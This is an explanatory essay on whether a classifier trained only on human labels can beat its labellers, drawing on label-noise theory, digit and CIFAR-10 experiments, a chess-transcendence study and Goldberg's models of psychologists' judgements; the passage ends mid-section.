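# Can a classifier trained only on human labels become more accurate than the people who labelled its data?

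## What would it mean for a classifier to be more accurate than the people who labelled its data?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or scans into healthy and diseased. The usual way to build one is supervised learning, in which nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. Developers collect examples with answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its outputs match those answers as closely as it can. In *How to create an AI startup – convince some humans to be your training set*, Leek (2016) describes deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as having the same parts: a prediction function with parameters, a training set for estimating them, and new data to run through the function afterwards. As the second half of his title suggests, the answers usually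 come from people.

A company might gather a hundred thousand photographs and pay people to say whether each one shows a dog. Each of these people is a labeller, and each answer is a human label, whether right or wrong. The ground truth is the correct answer, and something other than the labeller's opinion has to establish it, such as a biopsy for a tumour or a record of what stood in front of the camera for a photograph. When several people label the same picture, the answer most of them give is the consensus label. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image* describes two common labelling procedures. In one, people supply a fixed number of labels for each item and someone combines them. In the other, used for the large public photograph collection ImageNet, a search engine finds candidate pictures and people only check whether each one belongs.

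A consensus label can still be wrong, and the kind of error matters. A random error, such as a slip of the mouse or a lapse of attention, varies between labellers or from day to day and can't be predicted from the picture. A shared error is one that most labellers make on the same inputs, such as a picture of a shaggy white dog asleep on a shaggy white rug. An article from The Register, reposted as *Human Labelling leading AI astray*, reported that up to six per cent of ImageNet labels were wrong, and that chameleons were often labelled "green lizard" and vice versa. Such a regular confusion looks more like a shared error than a series of random ones.

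A cue is any property of the input that carries information about the right answer. Ears and muzzles are cues for dogs, and so are leads and tennis balls. *When data is messy* (Willison, 2020) relays the example of a neural network whose most important pixels for recognising tench, a freshwater fish, were human fingers on a green background, because most of the tench photographs in its training set showed anglers holding their catch. The training distribution is the kinds of pictures the training examples came from and how often each kind occurs. Fingers are a good cue for tench within that distribution, but they would be useless for a tench under water. A cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut. A difference between the training inputs and later ones is called a distribution shift.

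The last term is the prior, meaning the assumptions a learner starts with before it sees any data. For a neural network, people also call this its inductive bias. No training set contains every possible photograph, so a learner has to fill the gaps between examples, and its prior determines how. Suppose the truth follows a regular wave and two learners see the same few points on it. One predicts each new value by copying the nearest point it has seen, and the other fits a wave. They will agree on the examples and disagree nearly everywhere else, and the one that fits a wave will be right more often from the same data.

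### Cunningham's argument

That picture of the wave comes from Cunningham (2023), *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, a blog post revised in April 2024. He suggests that a classifier trained only on human labels could beat people at recognition tasks, most plausibly by "learning characteristic signs of dogs that humans do not". Roughly, people label clear photographs correctly using the signs they know, so any other sign that regularly appears with dogs also appears with the label "dog". A learner with a suitable prior might pick up that sign and use it on a photograph where the signs people rely on are missing.

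This is one of five mechanisms in his post, and the other four do not need any unknown signs of dogs.

- Noise: people give varying answers to the same question, and a model that always gives the typical answer loses much of the variation and the error that comes with it.
- Specialisation: people tend to answer questions they know about, so the typical answer to a question is often a specialist's answer. If a paediatric radiologist labelled the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist the animals', a model trained on both sets could outperform either of them.
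- Interpolation: a model can join pieces of knowledge that no single person holds together. One labeller might know greyhounds and another might know what wet dogs look like, and the model meets a wet greyhound.
- Priors: given the same examples, the model generalises from them differently from a person, and sometimes better.
- Tacit knowledge: people recognise things without being able to say how. A model that predicts their judgements accurately has that knowledge in its parameters, where a search procedure can use it, for instance to construct the image that people would rate most highly.

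Specialisation is a handicap where the people who talk most about a subject know least, and Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as likely cases. He had not found a crisp question that a language model could answer by interpolation and no human could. He also conceded that he knew of no clear-cut example of a language model beating a human because it had better priors. He points instead to work from the 1950s onwards in which simple regression formulas beat people at learning to predict from unfamiliar datasets, and beat experts at clinical judgements that rest on a few cues. He therefore had only hypothetical cases, at least among language models, of the mechanism he thinks most likely to produce a superhuman dog classifier.

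Later work has mostly kept to the less contentious part of the list. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation, which correspond closely to noise, specialisation and interpolation. Its account of generalisation does include a prior, since the model needs a bias towards simple solutions to combine one expert's fact with another's, but both facts were already in what the experts wrote. The three modes have no obvious place for a classifier that identifies dogs by a sign no labeller has ever noticed.

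### Four standards of "superhuman"

Whether a classifier is more accurate than "the labellers" depends on the standard it is compared with. Cunningham sets out four standards, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. Ann, Ben and Cara label the same ten photographs, and the photographer's notes record which photographs really show a dog.

| Photographs | Ann | Ben | Cara | Consensus label |
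|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3, 4 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 5, 6, 7 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | right | right | right | right |
| Mistakes in ten | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Cunningham defines his standards for numerical answers and measures error as the squared difference between the answer and the truth, averaged over questions. If "dog" counts as 1 and "no dog" as 0, the squared difference is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so a single labeller's error is the share of labels they get wrong.

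His weak standard is the average of the labellers' errors, here 4 mistakes in ten. The medium standard is the error of their averaged answer. On photograph 1, two of the three labellers are right, so the average misses the truth by a third and the squared gap is a ninth. The squared gaps for all ten photographs add up to about 2.2. Rounding each average to a yes or a no gives the consensus label, which has 2 mistakes. The strong standard is the error of the best single labeller, Ann, who makes 3 mistakes. The super-strong standard uses the answer of whichever labeller came closest to the truth on each photograph. All three labellers are wrong only on photograph 9, so the figure to match is 1 mistake.

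| Standard | The classifier's error must not exceed that of | Mistakes in the example | Mechanisms that can get there, according to Cunningham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the labellers on average | 4 | noise, specialisation |
| Medium | their averaged answer | 2 (2.2 before rounding) | noise, specialisation |
| Strong | the best labeller | 3 | noise, specialisation |
| Super-strong | the best labeller on each photograph | 1 | interpolation, priors, tacit knowledge |

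Either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to meet, as Cunningham points out. If Ann had got photographs 1 and 2 right, she would have made only one mistake and beaten the consensus. The medium standard is always at least as hard as the weak one if the consensus is an average of the labellers' answers. The average never has a larger squared error than the labellers have on average, and it has a smaller one whenever they disagree. Rounding the average to a majority vote removes that guarantee, because the vote is completely wrong on a picture like photograph 8, where two of the three labellers are wrong.

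Researchers on language models have tended to adopt the strong standard. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the game records of human chess players, and they use the title word for a model that scores strictly better than the best of the experts behind its data. In the example, a classifier could meet this standard just by reproducing the consensus label. It would make 2 mistakes to Ann's 3 without having found a dog that most of the labellers had missed.

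Specialisation can take a classifier a little further. If photograph 8 shows a breed that Ann knows well, and she supplied most of the training labels for that breed, the classifier may learn to answer as she would and get the picture right. It then makes one mistake and matches the super-strong standard, which Cunningham's inequality, as he writes it, allows. To beat that standard, it has to be right about photograph 9, where there is no correct human answer to copy. He thinks the model needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to do this. Probably only the first two can help a classifier. In his model, people already use their tacit knowledge when they answer a question, and the computer gains by searching for new things to make, such as a more persuasive text. Someone who looks at a photograph and says "dog" has already used whatever tacit knowledge they have.

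When the answers are yes or no, the super-strong standard also gets harder to meet with each added labeller, even one who knows nothing. Twenty people tossing coins would all be wrong about a given photograph only about once in a million times, so a classifier would need to be nearly perfect to match the luckiest of them on each picture. A total count of mistakes can also hide whether a classifier is right where the labellers are all wrong. A classifier that is right about photograph 9 and wrong about photograph 4 makes one mistake, the same as a classifier that merely follows Ann's labels at the right times. Cunningham says his averages can be taken over any subset of questions, and the useful subset here is the photographs that all or nearly all labellers get wrong.

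### The case for a lower ceiling

A more modest view of what human labels can do appears in the discussion of *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023), a collection of posts, begun in 2020, on how fast language models would improve on benchmarks as developers made them larger. A reader asked how a bigger model could become more intelligent than the people whose writing it learned from, and a commenter compared the situation to image classifiers trained on human labels. These can become cheaper than people, the commenter argued, and more consistent, because humans make uncorrelated errors and the most popular answer can therefore be better than a randomly chosen person's. But the commenter thought they could not become vastly better than people at classifying.

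In Cunningham's terms, the reply accepts noise and leaves out the rest. The word "uncorrelated" is important because, if labellers' errors were independent and each labeller were right more often than not, the consensus of enough labellers would almost always be right and a better prior would add almost nothing. If labellers share errors, the consensus stays wrong on some photographs however many people vote, leaving errors that a better prior might correct. The reply gives no reason why a classifier could not correct them. But Cunningham's argument does not establish that a classifier would, because the shared errors are also in its training labels, and a classifier that fits those labels closely enough will reproduce them.

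The two positions may also be less opposed than they look. People already recognise dogs in most photographs, so even a classifier that found every dog they miss would be only a few percentage points more accurate, which hardly anyone would call vast. According to the reply itself, a model of the whole internet might have latent abilities beyond any person's, which further training by trial and error could bring out, and no single human could optimally predict every next word of internet text.

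### Human judgements and recorded outcomes

Many reports of AI outperforming experts do not bear on this question, because the AI did not learn from the experts' opinions. Clarifai's *Artificial intelligence versus human recognition*, a post by a company that sells image recognition, describes the difference in radiology. Radiologists used to study reference images labelled by a board of more experienced radiologists. Developers can now label images using patient outcomes and tests other than the image. A model trained on patient outcomes learns from the ground truth, or something close to it, rather than from human labels like the board's. If it then outperforms radiologists, that is because its labels were more accurate than the ones they could have given it.

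News reports seldom distinguish between learning from human labels and learning from recorded outcomes. TechRadar's *AI is better at picking which puppy will make a good guide* reports on a University of East London project in which one model predicted with 80 per cent accuracy, over a twelve-month period, which dogs would succeed. A training school can look up whether a puppy eventually qualified. A model that learned from such records could predict better than the trainers, but that would not show what can be learned from trainers' opinions. Cunningham makes the same distinction for games, where a program that improves by playing against itself observes directly whether it has won, and so is not imitating anybody.

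The line is harder to see in his own illustration of better priors. Suppose a language model trains on centuries of astronomical observations that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer would, using the human theory. If asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may follow the cycle and be more accurate. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a similar example from history: Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of planets, and Johannes Kepler found in those records the elliptical orbits that Brahe had not. Both examples show that a learner can get more out of data than the person who wrote it down. But Brahe's tables were measurements, so the sky determined each entry, within the accuracy of his instruments, whatever he believed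 about orbits. A label on a photograph of a dog is a person's judgment, and if that judgment is wrong, the label doesn't record what the photograph shows. The analogy therefore holds only for photographs that people label correctly.

Text that people have put online mixes both kinds of material, along with some that is neither. A comment in the discussion *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* notes that this text can include output from superhuman processes such as chess engines. A language model that plays chess well after training on engine games has not surpassed the engines it learned from.

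### Two tests

Most existing benchmarks could not show that a classifier recognises dogs that people miss, because their answer keys are human labels. On photograph 9, a classifier that correctly answered "dog" would be marked wrong, and the three labellers who missed the dog would be marked right. Cunningham gives this as a reason why the evidence is so unclear. Whether a dog was in front of the camera doesn't depend on what people think, but for some tasks no better key than human judgement exists even in principle. A sentence means, more or less, what people take it to mean, and a content moderation rule often means what a majority of paid raters or a senior employee says it means, so nobody can be right if all of those people disagree.

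He proposes two ways to build a test that could detect the difference. One is to take new photographs of dogs, and of scenes without dogs, and record which is which at the time, so that nobody has to label the pictures by looking at them. This test keeps pictures in which the dog is hard to see, whereas a collection of photographs that people have already identified as dogs will lack many of them. The other way is to degrade existing photographs. The tester takes a picture so clear that its label is beyond reasonable doubt, blurs it, and gives the blurred copy to people and to the classifier. The answer key is still a human label, but the person who gave it saw the clear picture.

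The second test requires care in choosing the training data. Clarifai recommends blurring easy images and training on the copies because, it says, the system will learn from them even when people can no longer tell what they show. This may well improve the classifier, but it also gives it correct labels for pictures that no human could have labelled, which is much closer to training on outcomes. A test of Cunningham's claim would have to exclude such copies from the training set or have people label the blurred versions.

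Neither test distinguishes a better prior from averaged-out noise unless the tester also collects answers from several people for every picture. The tester can then compare the classifier to the consensus and look separately at the pictures that everybody got wrong.

It is still unclear what should count as the right answer. Cunningham notes in a footnote that any arrangement of pixels could have come from endlessly many scenes, so he defines the ground truth of a picture as the probability, in ordinary circumstances, that a scene with a dog in it produced those pixels. The photographer's notes record what was there on one occasion. The two agree when the picture is clear. If it is blurred into a brown smear, the best possible answer may be something like "dog, 60 per cent", and a classifier that gives that answer will still be wrong, according to the notes, about four such pictures in ten.

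## How can a classifier end up with fewer errors than its labels contain?

A classifier can avoid most of its labellers' random errors by choosing the label that people most often give to similar pictures. It learns to do this through the usual training procedure, which penalises it more when it assigns less probability to the label a person supplied. If a hundred photographs are so alike that the classifier cannot tell them apart, and people labelled 70 of them "dog" and 30 "no dog", the total penalty is smallest when the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 70 per cent for every photograph. When it has to give a single answer, it chooses the more probable one, so it answers "dog" all hundred times. If all the photographs do show dogs, the labels contained 30 errors and the classifier makes none.

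The votes come from different pictures, so the correct labels on a photograph's neighbours can outvote a wrong label on it even if each of the hundred photographs had only one labeller. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) compared spending a fixed budget on several labels per example with spending it on one label each for more examples. They used a training method that also estimates each labeller's reliability from how often they agree with the classifier, and proved that single labels are the better use of the budget once labellers are accurate enough. Their experiments, with simulated labellers on ImageNet and real crowd labels on the MS-COCO photograph collection, supported this result. The proof assumes that a labeller's chance of error depends only on the picture's class, so a given labeller is equally likely to mislabel any picture of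 a dog.

### How many of the labels can be wrong?

Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits, so there are ten possible answers. With probability p, something replaces the correct label with one of the nine wrong ones, chosen evenly. The truth then keeps a share of 1 − p of the labels, and each wrong digit gets p/9. The truth remains the most probable label as long as

1 − p > p/9.

The correct class gets more labels than any other when 1 − p > p/9, so p has to be below 0.9. At p = 0.8, four labels in five are wrong, but the correct class still gets a share of 0.20, while each wrong class gets about 0.09 because the errors are split among nine classes. For K classes, the limit is (K − 1)/K. With only two classes it falls to one half, because all the errors go to the same wrong class.

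If 20% of labels name the correct class and about 9% name each wrong class, it takes many labels for the correct class to reliably get the most. Among ten labels, the correct class gets two on average and each wrong class a little under one, so a wrong class will often get the most by chance. Among 400 labels, the averages are 80 and about 36, so a wrong class is very unlikely to get the most.

Some digits are smudged, and the best possible answer for them is itself a probability. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, show that evenly spread errors do no harm there either. For ten classes, the share of labels that a digit receives is

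p/9 + (1 − 10p/9) × (the true probability of that digit).

As long as p is below 0.9, the multiplier is positive, so a digit with a higher true probability also gets more labels. If a smudge is a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4, then at p = 0.8 about 15.6 per cent of its labels are 7 and 13.3 per cent are 1. The most common label is still 7, although its lead has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about two. Priebe and colleagues combine this result with earlier proofs that certain neural networks converge on the right probabilities when they have unlimited data. Their theorem therefore does not establish how many labels such a network needs.

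The limit of 0.9 depends on the errors being spread evenly across the wrong digits. When Priebe and colleagues made every wrong label the next digit up, so that every mislabelled 3 became a 4, the limit dropped to 0.5, because above that rate more 3s were labelled 4 than 3.

Lopsided labelling errors do more harm when pictures are ambiguous. Suppose a brown smear has a 60 per cent chance of being a dog, and labellers miss 30 per cent of dogs but call only 5 per cent of other things dogs. The smear will then be labelled "dog" 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44 per cent of the time. A classifier that follows the majority will answer "no dog" even though "dog" is more likely to be correct, and even though each labeller is usually right about both dogs and other things. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that, in general, it is enough for the correct label to be the most common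 one if every picture fully determines its answer, but that only evenly spread errors are safe in every case if pictures may be ambiguous.

### Digits with corrupted labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tested the idea in *Who Said What* (2017) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known answers. The digits were a demonstration in a paper mainly about doctors' gradings of eye photographs. They changed each training label to a random wrong digit with a fixed probability, trained a small neural network on 50,000 of the images, and tested it on 10,000 others with correct labels.

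| Training labels that are wrong | Share of the true digit | Share of each wrong digit | Network's test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0 | 1.01% |
| half | 0.50 | 0.06 | 2.29% |
| 80 per cent | 0.20 | 0.09 | 8.23% |

When 80 per cent of its training labels were wrong, the network misclassified one in twelve new digits. Its error rate rose abruptly when even more of the labels were wrong, as expected from the arithmetic.

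Guan and colleagues corrupted the labels once, before training began, and kept them fixed. This matches how human mistakes affect training, because a mislabelled photograph stays mislabelled in the dataset and a classifier can learn its correct label only from other photographs. A network passes over its training images many times. If a program had drawn a fresh label at each pass, an image of a 7 seen fifty times would have been labelled 7 about ten times and each other digit four or five times, so the network could have learned the correct label from that image alone.

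The same paper estimates how many bad labels it takes to replace a good one by comparing how much information each carries about the truth. A correct digit label carries 2.3 units (the natural logarithm of ten), while a label that is right 20 per cent of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, it takes about 52 bad labels to replace one good one, and 60,000 bad labels should be worth about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, Guan and colleagues needed about 1,000 correct labels to get a similar result. The network had therefore extracted roughly all the information in the bad labels, but random errors greatly increase the number of labels needed.

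In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on labels that were barely more accurate than chance. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each one. At that maximum, about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, because some random labels are right by accident, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. In the terms used above, p was about 0.89. Their best network still classified 91 per cent of new digits correctly. Noisier labels had to be more numerous. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy took 2,000 correctly labelled examples among 22,000 when there were ten random ones for each, and 10,000 among 510,000 when there were fifty.

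Their design mostly reused the same images, giving each one its correct label once and random labels the other times, which Guan and colleagues took care to avoid. When they put the random labels on new images instead, in a test with 2,500 correct labels, the results were practically identical. They also tried using twenty noisy labels for each correct one, with some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one.

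In both digit experiments, a random number generator made the labelling mistakes. A person might confuse a badly written 4 with a 9, but the generator's mistakes didn't depend on how a digit was written. The experiments therefore show what voting can do with random errors, but not how much human error is random.

### When a network memorises its labels

Voting works only if the classifier treats similar pictures alike. A large network can have enough parameters to memorise each training picture's label, including the wrong ones. If it does, similar pictures no longer correct a wrong label. Zhu and colleagues saw this with ResNet-50, a widely used image network. When they trained the whole network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy fell steadily as they corrupted more labels.

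This seems to conflict with Rolnick and colleagues' finding that larger networks are more robust than smaller ones. The supply of correct labels probably explains part of the difference. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels to a fixed number of right ones, whereas corrupting a fixed dataset replaces a right label with each wrong one. They argue that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones.

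Zhu and colleagues avoided the memorising by training in two steps. They used DINOv2, a network that had learned from images without labels, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers describing its content. Then they fitted a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class, to the noisy labels without correcting for the errors. The linear classifier is too simple to memorise many individual mistakes, and its accuracy barely changed as more labels were corrupted.

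They also tried labels with real human errors, using a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled. In the worst set, 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, judged by the dataset's original labels, but the classifier trained on them was wrong on only 4.3 per cent of the test photographs. This is better evidence than the digits because people made the mistakes. However, some of the accuracy came from DINOv2, which had already learned much of what makes photographs alike without using any labels.

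### Chess players who vote

A classifier that always gives its most probable answer already works like a vote. Language models usually don't, because they draw each next piece of text at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier options. At temperature 1, the model uses the probabilities as it learned them. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. If three moves have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the first rises to about 47 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and to about 90 per cent at 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always picks the first move.

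Zhang and colleagues used chess to test how this affects a model's skill. Their model, ChessFormer, has 50 million parameters, which is small for a language model. The training games came from a database of about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate versions on games between players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500. They gave each version only the written moves and the result of each game, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each version, they had it play a hundred games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels. It lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move five times in a row.

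In the paper's theory, an "expert" is anyone whose moves or labels are in the data. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question, a model that reproduces the experts' mixture of moves exactly and draws from it at random earns the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best expert. The next proposition is that a model will beat the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most common move would do so.

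Two further propositions describe cases in which that condition holds. In the first, a single expert knows the best move but sometimes plays at random, and a model trained only on that expert's moves can surpass the expert at low temperature. In the second, there are several experts, each perfect in one kind of position and random in the rest. Experts who know a position all choose the right move, while the others spread their choices at random, so the most common move is always the right one. Both proofs depend on the assumption that mistakes are random.

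An invented chess position shows why the mistakes have to differ. Suppose every player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. Half the players otherwise lose a rook, and the other half otherwise lose their queen. Of all the moves played, 40 per cent are the best move, 30 per cent lose the rook and 30 per cent lose the queen. A model trained on their moves and run at a temperature near zero therefore plays the best move every time, even though every player usually blunders. If all the players lost the rook when they blundered, that mistake would make up 60 per cent of the moves, and the same model would lose the rook every time, which is worse than any of the players.

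At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent of the available points in their games. There was no such gain at temperature 1. The version trained on players rated below 1500 did not play above 1500 at any temperature.

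Most of the gain came from a minority of positions. In a hundred games by the first of these models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 per cent to 30 per cent. The model had stopped making some of the blunders that players in its training data made at different moments, but it was not playing brilliantly, since it still disagreed with Stockfish on seven moves in ten. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a newsletter essay on the study, compares the effect to averaging a crowd's guesses of the weight of an ox at a fair.

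Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than a hundred times in a million games, and found that variety fell as the cap rose. Those positions are mostly openings, along with some endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. None of the three versions played clearly above 1500, and the measurement does not rule out that this is simply the best a network of this size can learn to play without seeing the board.

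The vote also cannot be a literal count, because from about the fifteenth move on, the same position rarely appears twice in the training data. The model has to pool what players did in positions that it represents as similar. The paper offers some evidence that it does, in a map of the model's internal representations where positions with similar prospects lie close together.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to ordinary classification. Five simulated experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a different distorted copy of the true rule. A simple model then learned from 10,000 points, each labelled by one expert. The model outperformed the best expert when the experts' distortions were large and the model's temperature was low.

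### Facts from simulated experts

The main follow-up, from 2025, uses invented facts instead of chess. Abreu and colleagues created a web of about 54,500 facts about fictional people and places, which no language model could have seen in training, and had simulated experts write about them. In the test of voting, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest, with wrong answers that differed between experts. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When its answers were sampled at temperature 1, it stayed close to a single expert's 20 per cent. The test makes voting look easier than it would be with the ten classes of the digit experiments, because the wrong answers could be spread over far more options, such as the many possible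 false birthplaces.

Abreu and colleagues also test specialisation, where people who know a subject have more influence on the vote because they write more about it. They derive that a model can beat both of two experts only if, on average over the test questions, the expert with the better answers also supplies more of the data. In their simulation, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only one per cent or ten per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to what they knew. The equivalent for photographs would be to let people skip the breeds they cannot recognise.

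They also tested interpolation, using questions that required a model to join facts from two experts, and found much smaller gains. After training on 80,000 examples that each joined facts known to a single expert, a larger model answered 34 per cent of the new questions, against 20 per cent for a crude shortcut. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60 per cent, though each step was then a fact that one of the experts knew.

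### Where voting stops

With more data, a classifier that uses majority voting gets closer to the answer that most people would give for each kind of picture. It can become more accurate than the consensus label of any three people, because the result of three votes still depends a good deal on chance and the classifier uses thousands. In the earlier example, Ben and Cara outvoted Ann on photograph 8. The classifier would label that photograph correctly if most other people agreed with Ann.

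Zhu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error that remains. Suppose that for a share ε of the inputs the labels carry no usable signal about the truth, for instance because the most common label is wrong. With K classes, no method that learns only from those labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε(K − 1)/K above the best possible, however many labels it has, because a blind guess on those inputs is right one time in K. This is a worst-case result for a learner that makes no further assumptions, so a learner whose prior happens to suit the problem may do better.

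For the human labels on CIFAR-10, they estimate that ε is at most 4 per cent, even in the set where 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. If so, voting would remove most of the labelling errors, and their classifier, with an error rate of 4.3 per cent, had little left to gain from it. The two figures are not independent, because the estimate comes from comparing classifiers of the same type trained on clean and on noisy labels.

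If most people would miss the dog in photograph 9, a thousand more labels on pictures like it will only make "no dog" more likely to be the majority label.

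## Does a statistical model of a professional's judgements beat the professional?

A formula fitted to one person's judgements can be more accurate than that person, even though the fitting uses no information about which judgements were right. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and the formula is a model of the judge. A statistician estimates how much weight the person usually gives to each piece of information, then applies those weights identically to every case. The voting described so far mostly pooled many people's labels, but a model of the judge needs only one person's.

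Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, starts with the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges how much danger each caller is in but only occasionally finds out what happened. Without reliable records of outcomes, nobody can fit a formula to predict them directly. The psychologist is sometimes tired, bored or distracted, and so gives different answers to identical cases. Goldberg reasoned that this inconsistency can only make the judgements less accurate, and that a formula fitted to those judgements might keep the psychologist's strategy while removing the inconsistency.

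### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

To test this on a task with known answers, he used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had all completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that produces 11 scores, and each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which then covered anxiety and similar conditions. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at each set of scores and rated, on an 11-step scale, how psychotic the patient seemed.

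Goldberg then fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The regression is a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with the weights chosen to match the ratings as closely as possible. He measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and diagnoses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

| | Psychologists' own ratings | Models of their ratings |
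|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical (the mean of 29) | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The gain was small, about 0.03 on average, but no psychologist beat their own model by more than a tiny margin.

The diagnoses were clinical judgements, so they are a weaker ground truth than a biopsy. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, presumably meaning that the people who made those diagnoses had not relied on the questionnaire. The typical model was ahead in two of the three. In the other, with 181 patients, it was behind by 0.067, its only sizeable deficit across the seven samples.

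### Where the gain comes from

Goldberg's equation splits a model's advantage over its judge into something gained and something lost:

advantage = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Re, which describes the task, is the correlation between the true diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores. Rs, which describes the judge, is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the weighted sum fitted to those ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums, so it is high when the psychologist's weights give similar predictions to the best weights.

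Subtracting each sum's predictions from the diagnoses or ratings it was fitted to leaves two sets of remainders, and C is the correlation between them. C is positive if the psychologist picks up something valid that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a combination of two scores that means more than either does alone.

The equation follows from two simpler ones. The judge's accuracy is G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²), and the model's is G·Re. The model gains because its accuracy is not multiplied by Rs, but it loses the term containing C.

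| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gained | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Lost | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Advantage of the model | 0.026 | −0.016 |

For the typical psychologist, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072. The loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046, where 0.89 and 0.64 are the square roots. The difference is 0.026. Goldberg's figure is 0.028 because he used unrounded values.

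The second column shows why modelling stopped helping once he had averaged the 29 psychologists. Averaging had already removed much of their inconsistency, so Rs rose from 0.77 to 0.89 and the possible gain halved. The loss grew slightly, because noise now hid less of the valid judgement that a weighted sum can't express. If the individual models had beaten the psychologists by finding a sign of psychosis that all of them had missed, averaging the ratings could not have supplied that sign, and a model of the average should still have beaten the average itself. It did slightly worse, so the individual models' gain came from removing inconsistency.

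"Inconsistency" has a broad meaning here. A low Rs can mean that a psychologist rates the same scores differently on different days, or that the psychologist has a steady personal habit that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Goldberg cites ten years of earlier research in which such formulas predicted judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which suggests that most of the inconsistency was day-to-day variation. Averaging across people removes both kinds as long as different people have different habits.

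The typical model meets only the weak standard set out earlier. It scores 0.31, which is higher than the average psychologist's score but lower than that of their averaged rating (0.35) or the best psychologist (0.39). The best model scores 0.43, higher than every psychologist and their averaged rating. It was a model of the psychologist who ranked third, and somebody without the diagnoses would not have known to choose it. Goldberg tried to identify the best judge from the ratings alone, but neither a high Rs nor close agreement with the group average was a reliable guide.

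The 11 scores contained more information than any of the psychologists extracted. A regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, and a simple formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44. The model of the averaged ratings used the same scores and was perfectly consistent, yet it reached only 0.33, so its weights must have been wrong. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing, who warned that if judges share misconceptions about the value of some piece of information, a formula fitted to their decisions will misuse it too.

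### New patients

A formula with 11 adjustable weights can be accurate on the cases used to fit it but less accurate on others. Goldberg therefore fitted each model to some of the patients and compared it with its psychologist on the rest.

| Patients used to fit the model | Patients used to test it | Comparisons in which the model was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 431 | 86 per cent |
| 123 | 738 | 79 per cent |
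| 86 | 775 | 72 per cent |

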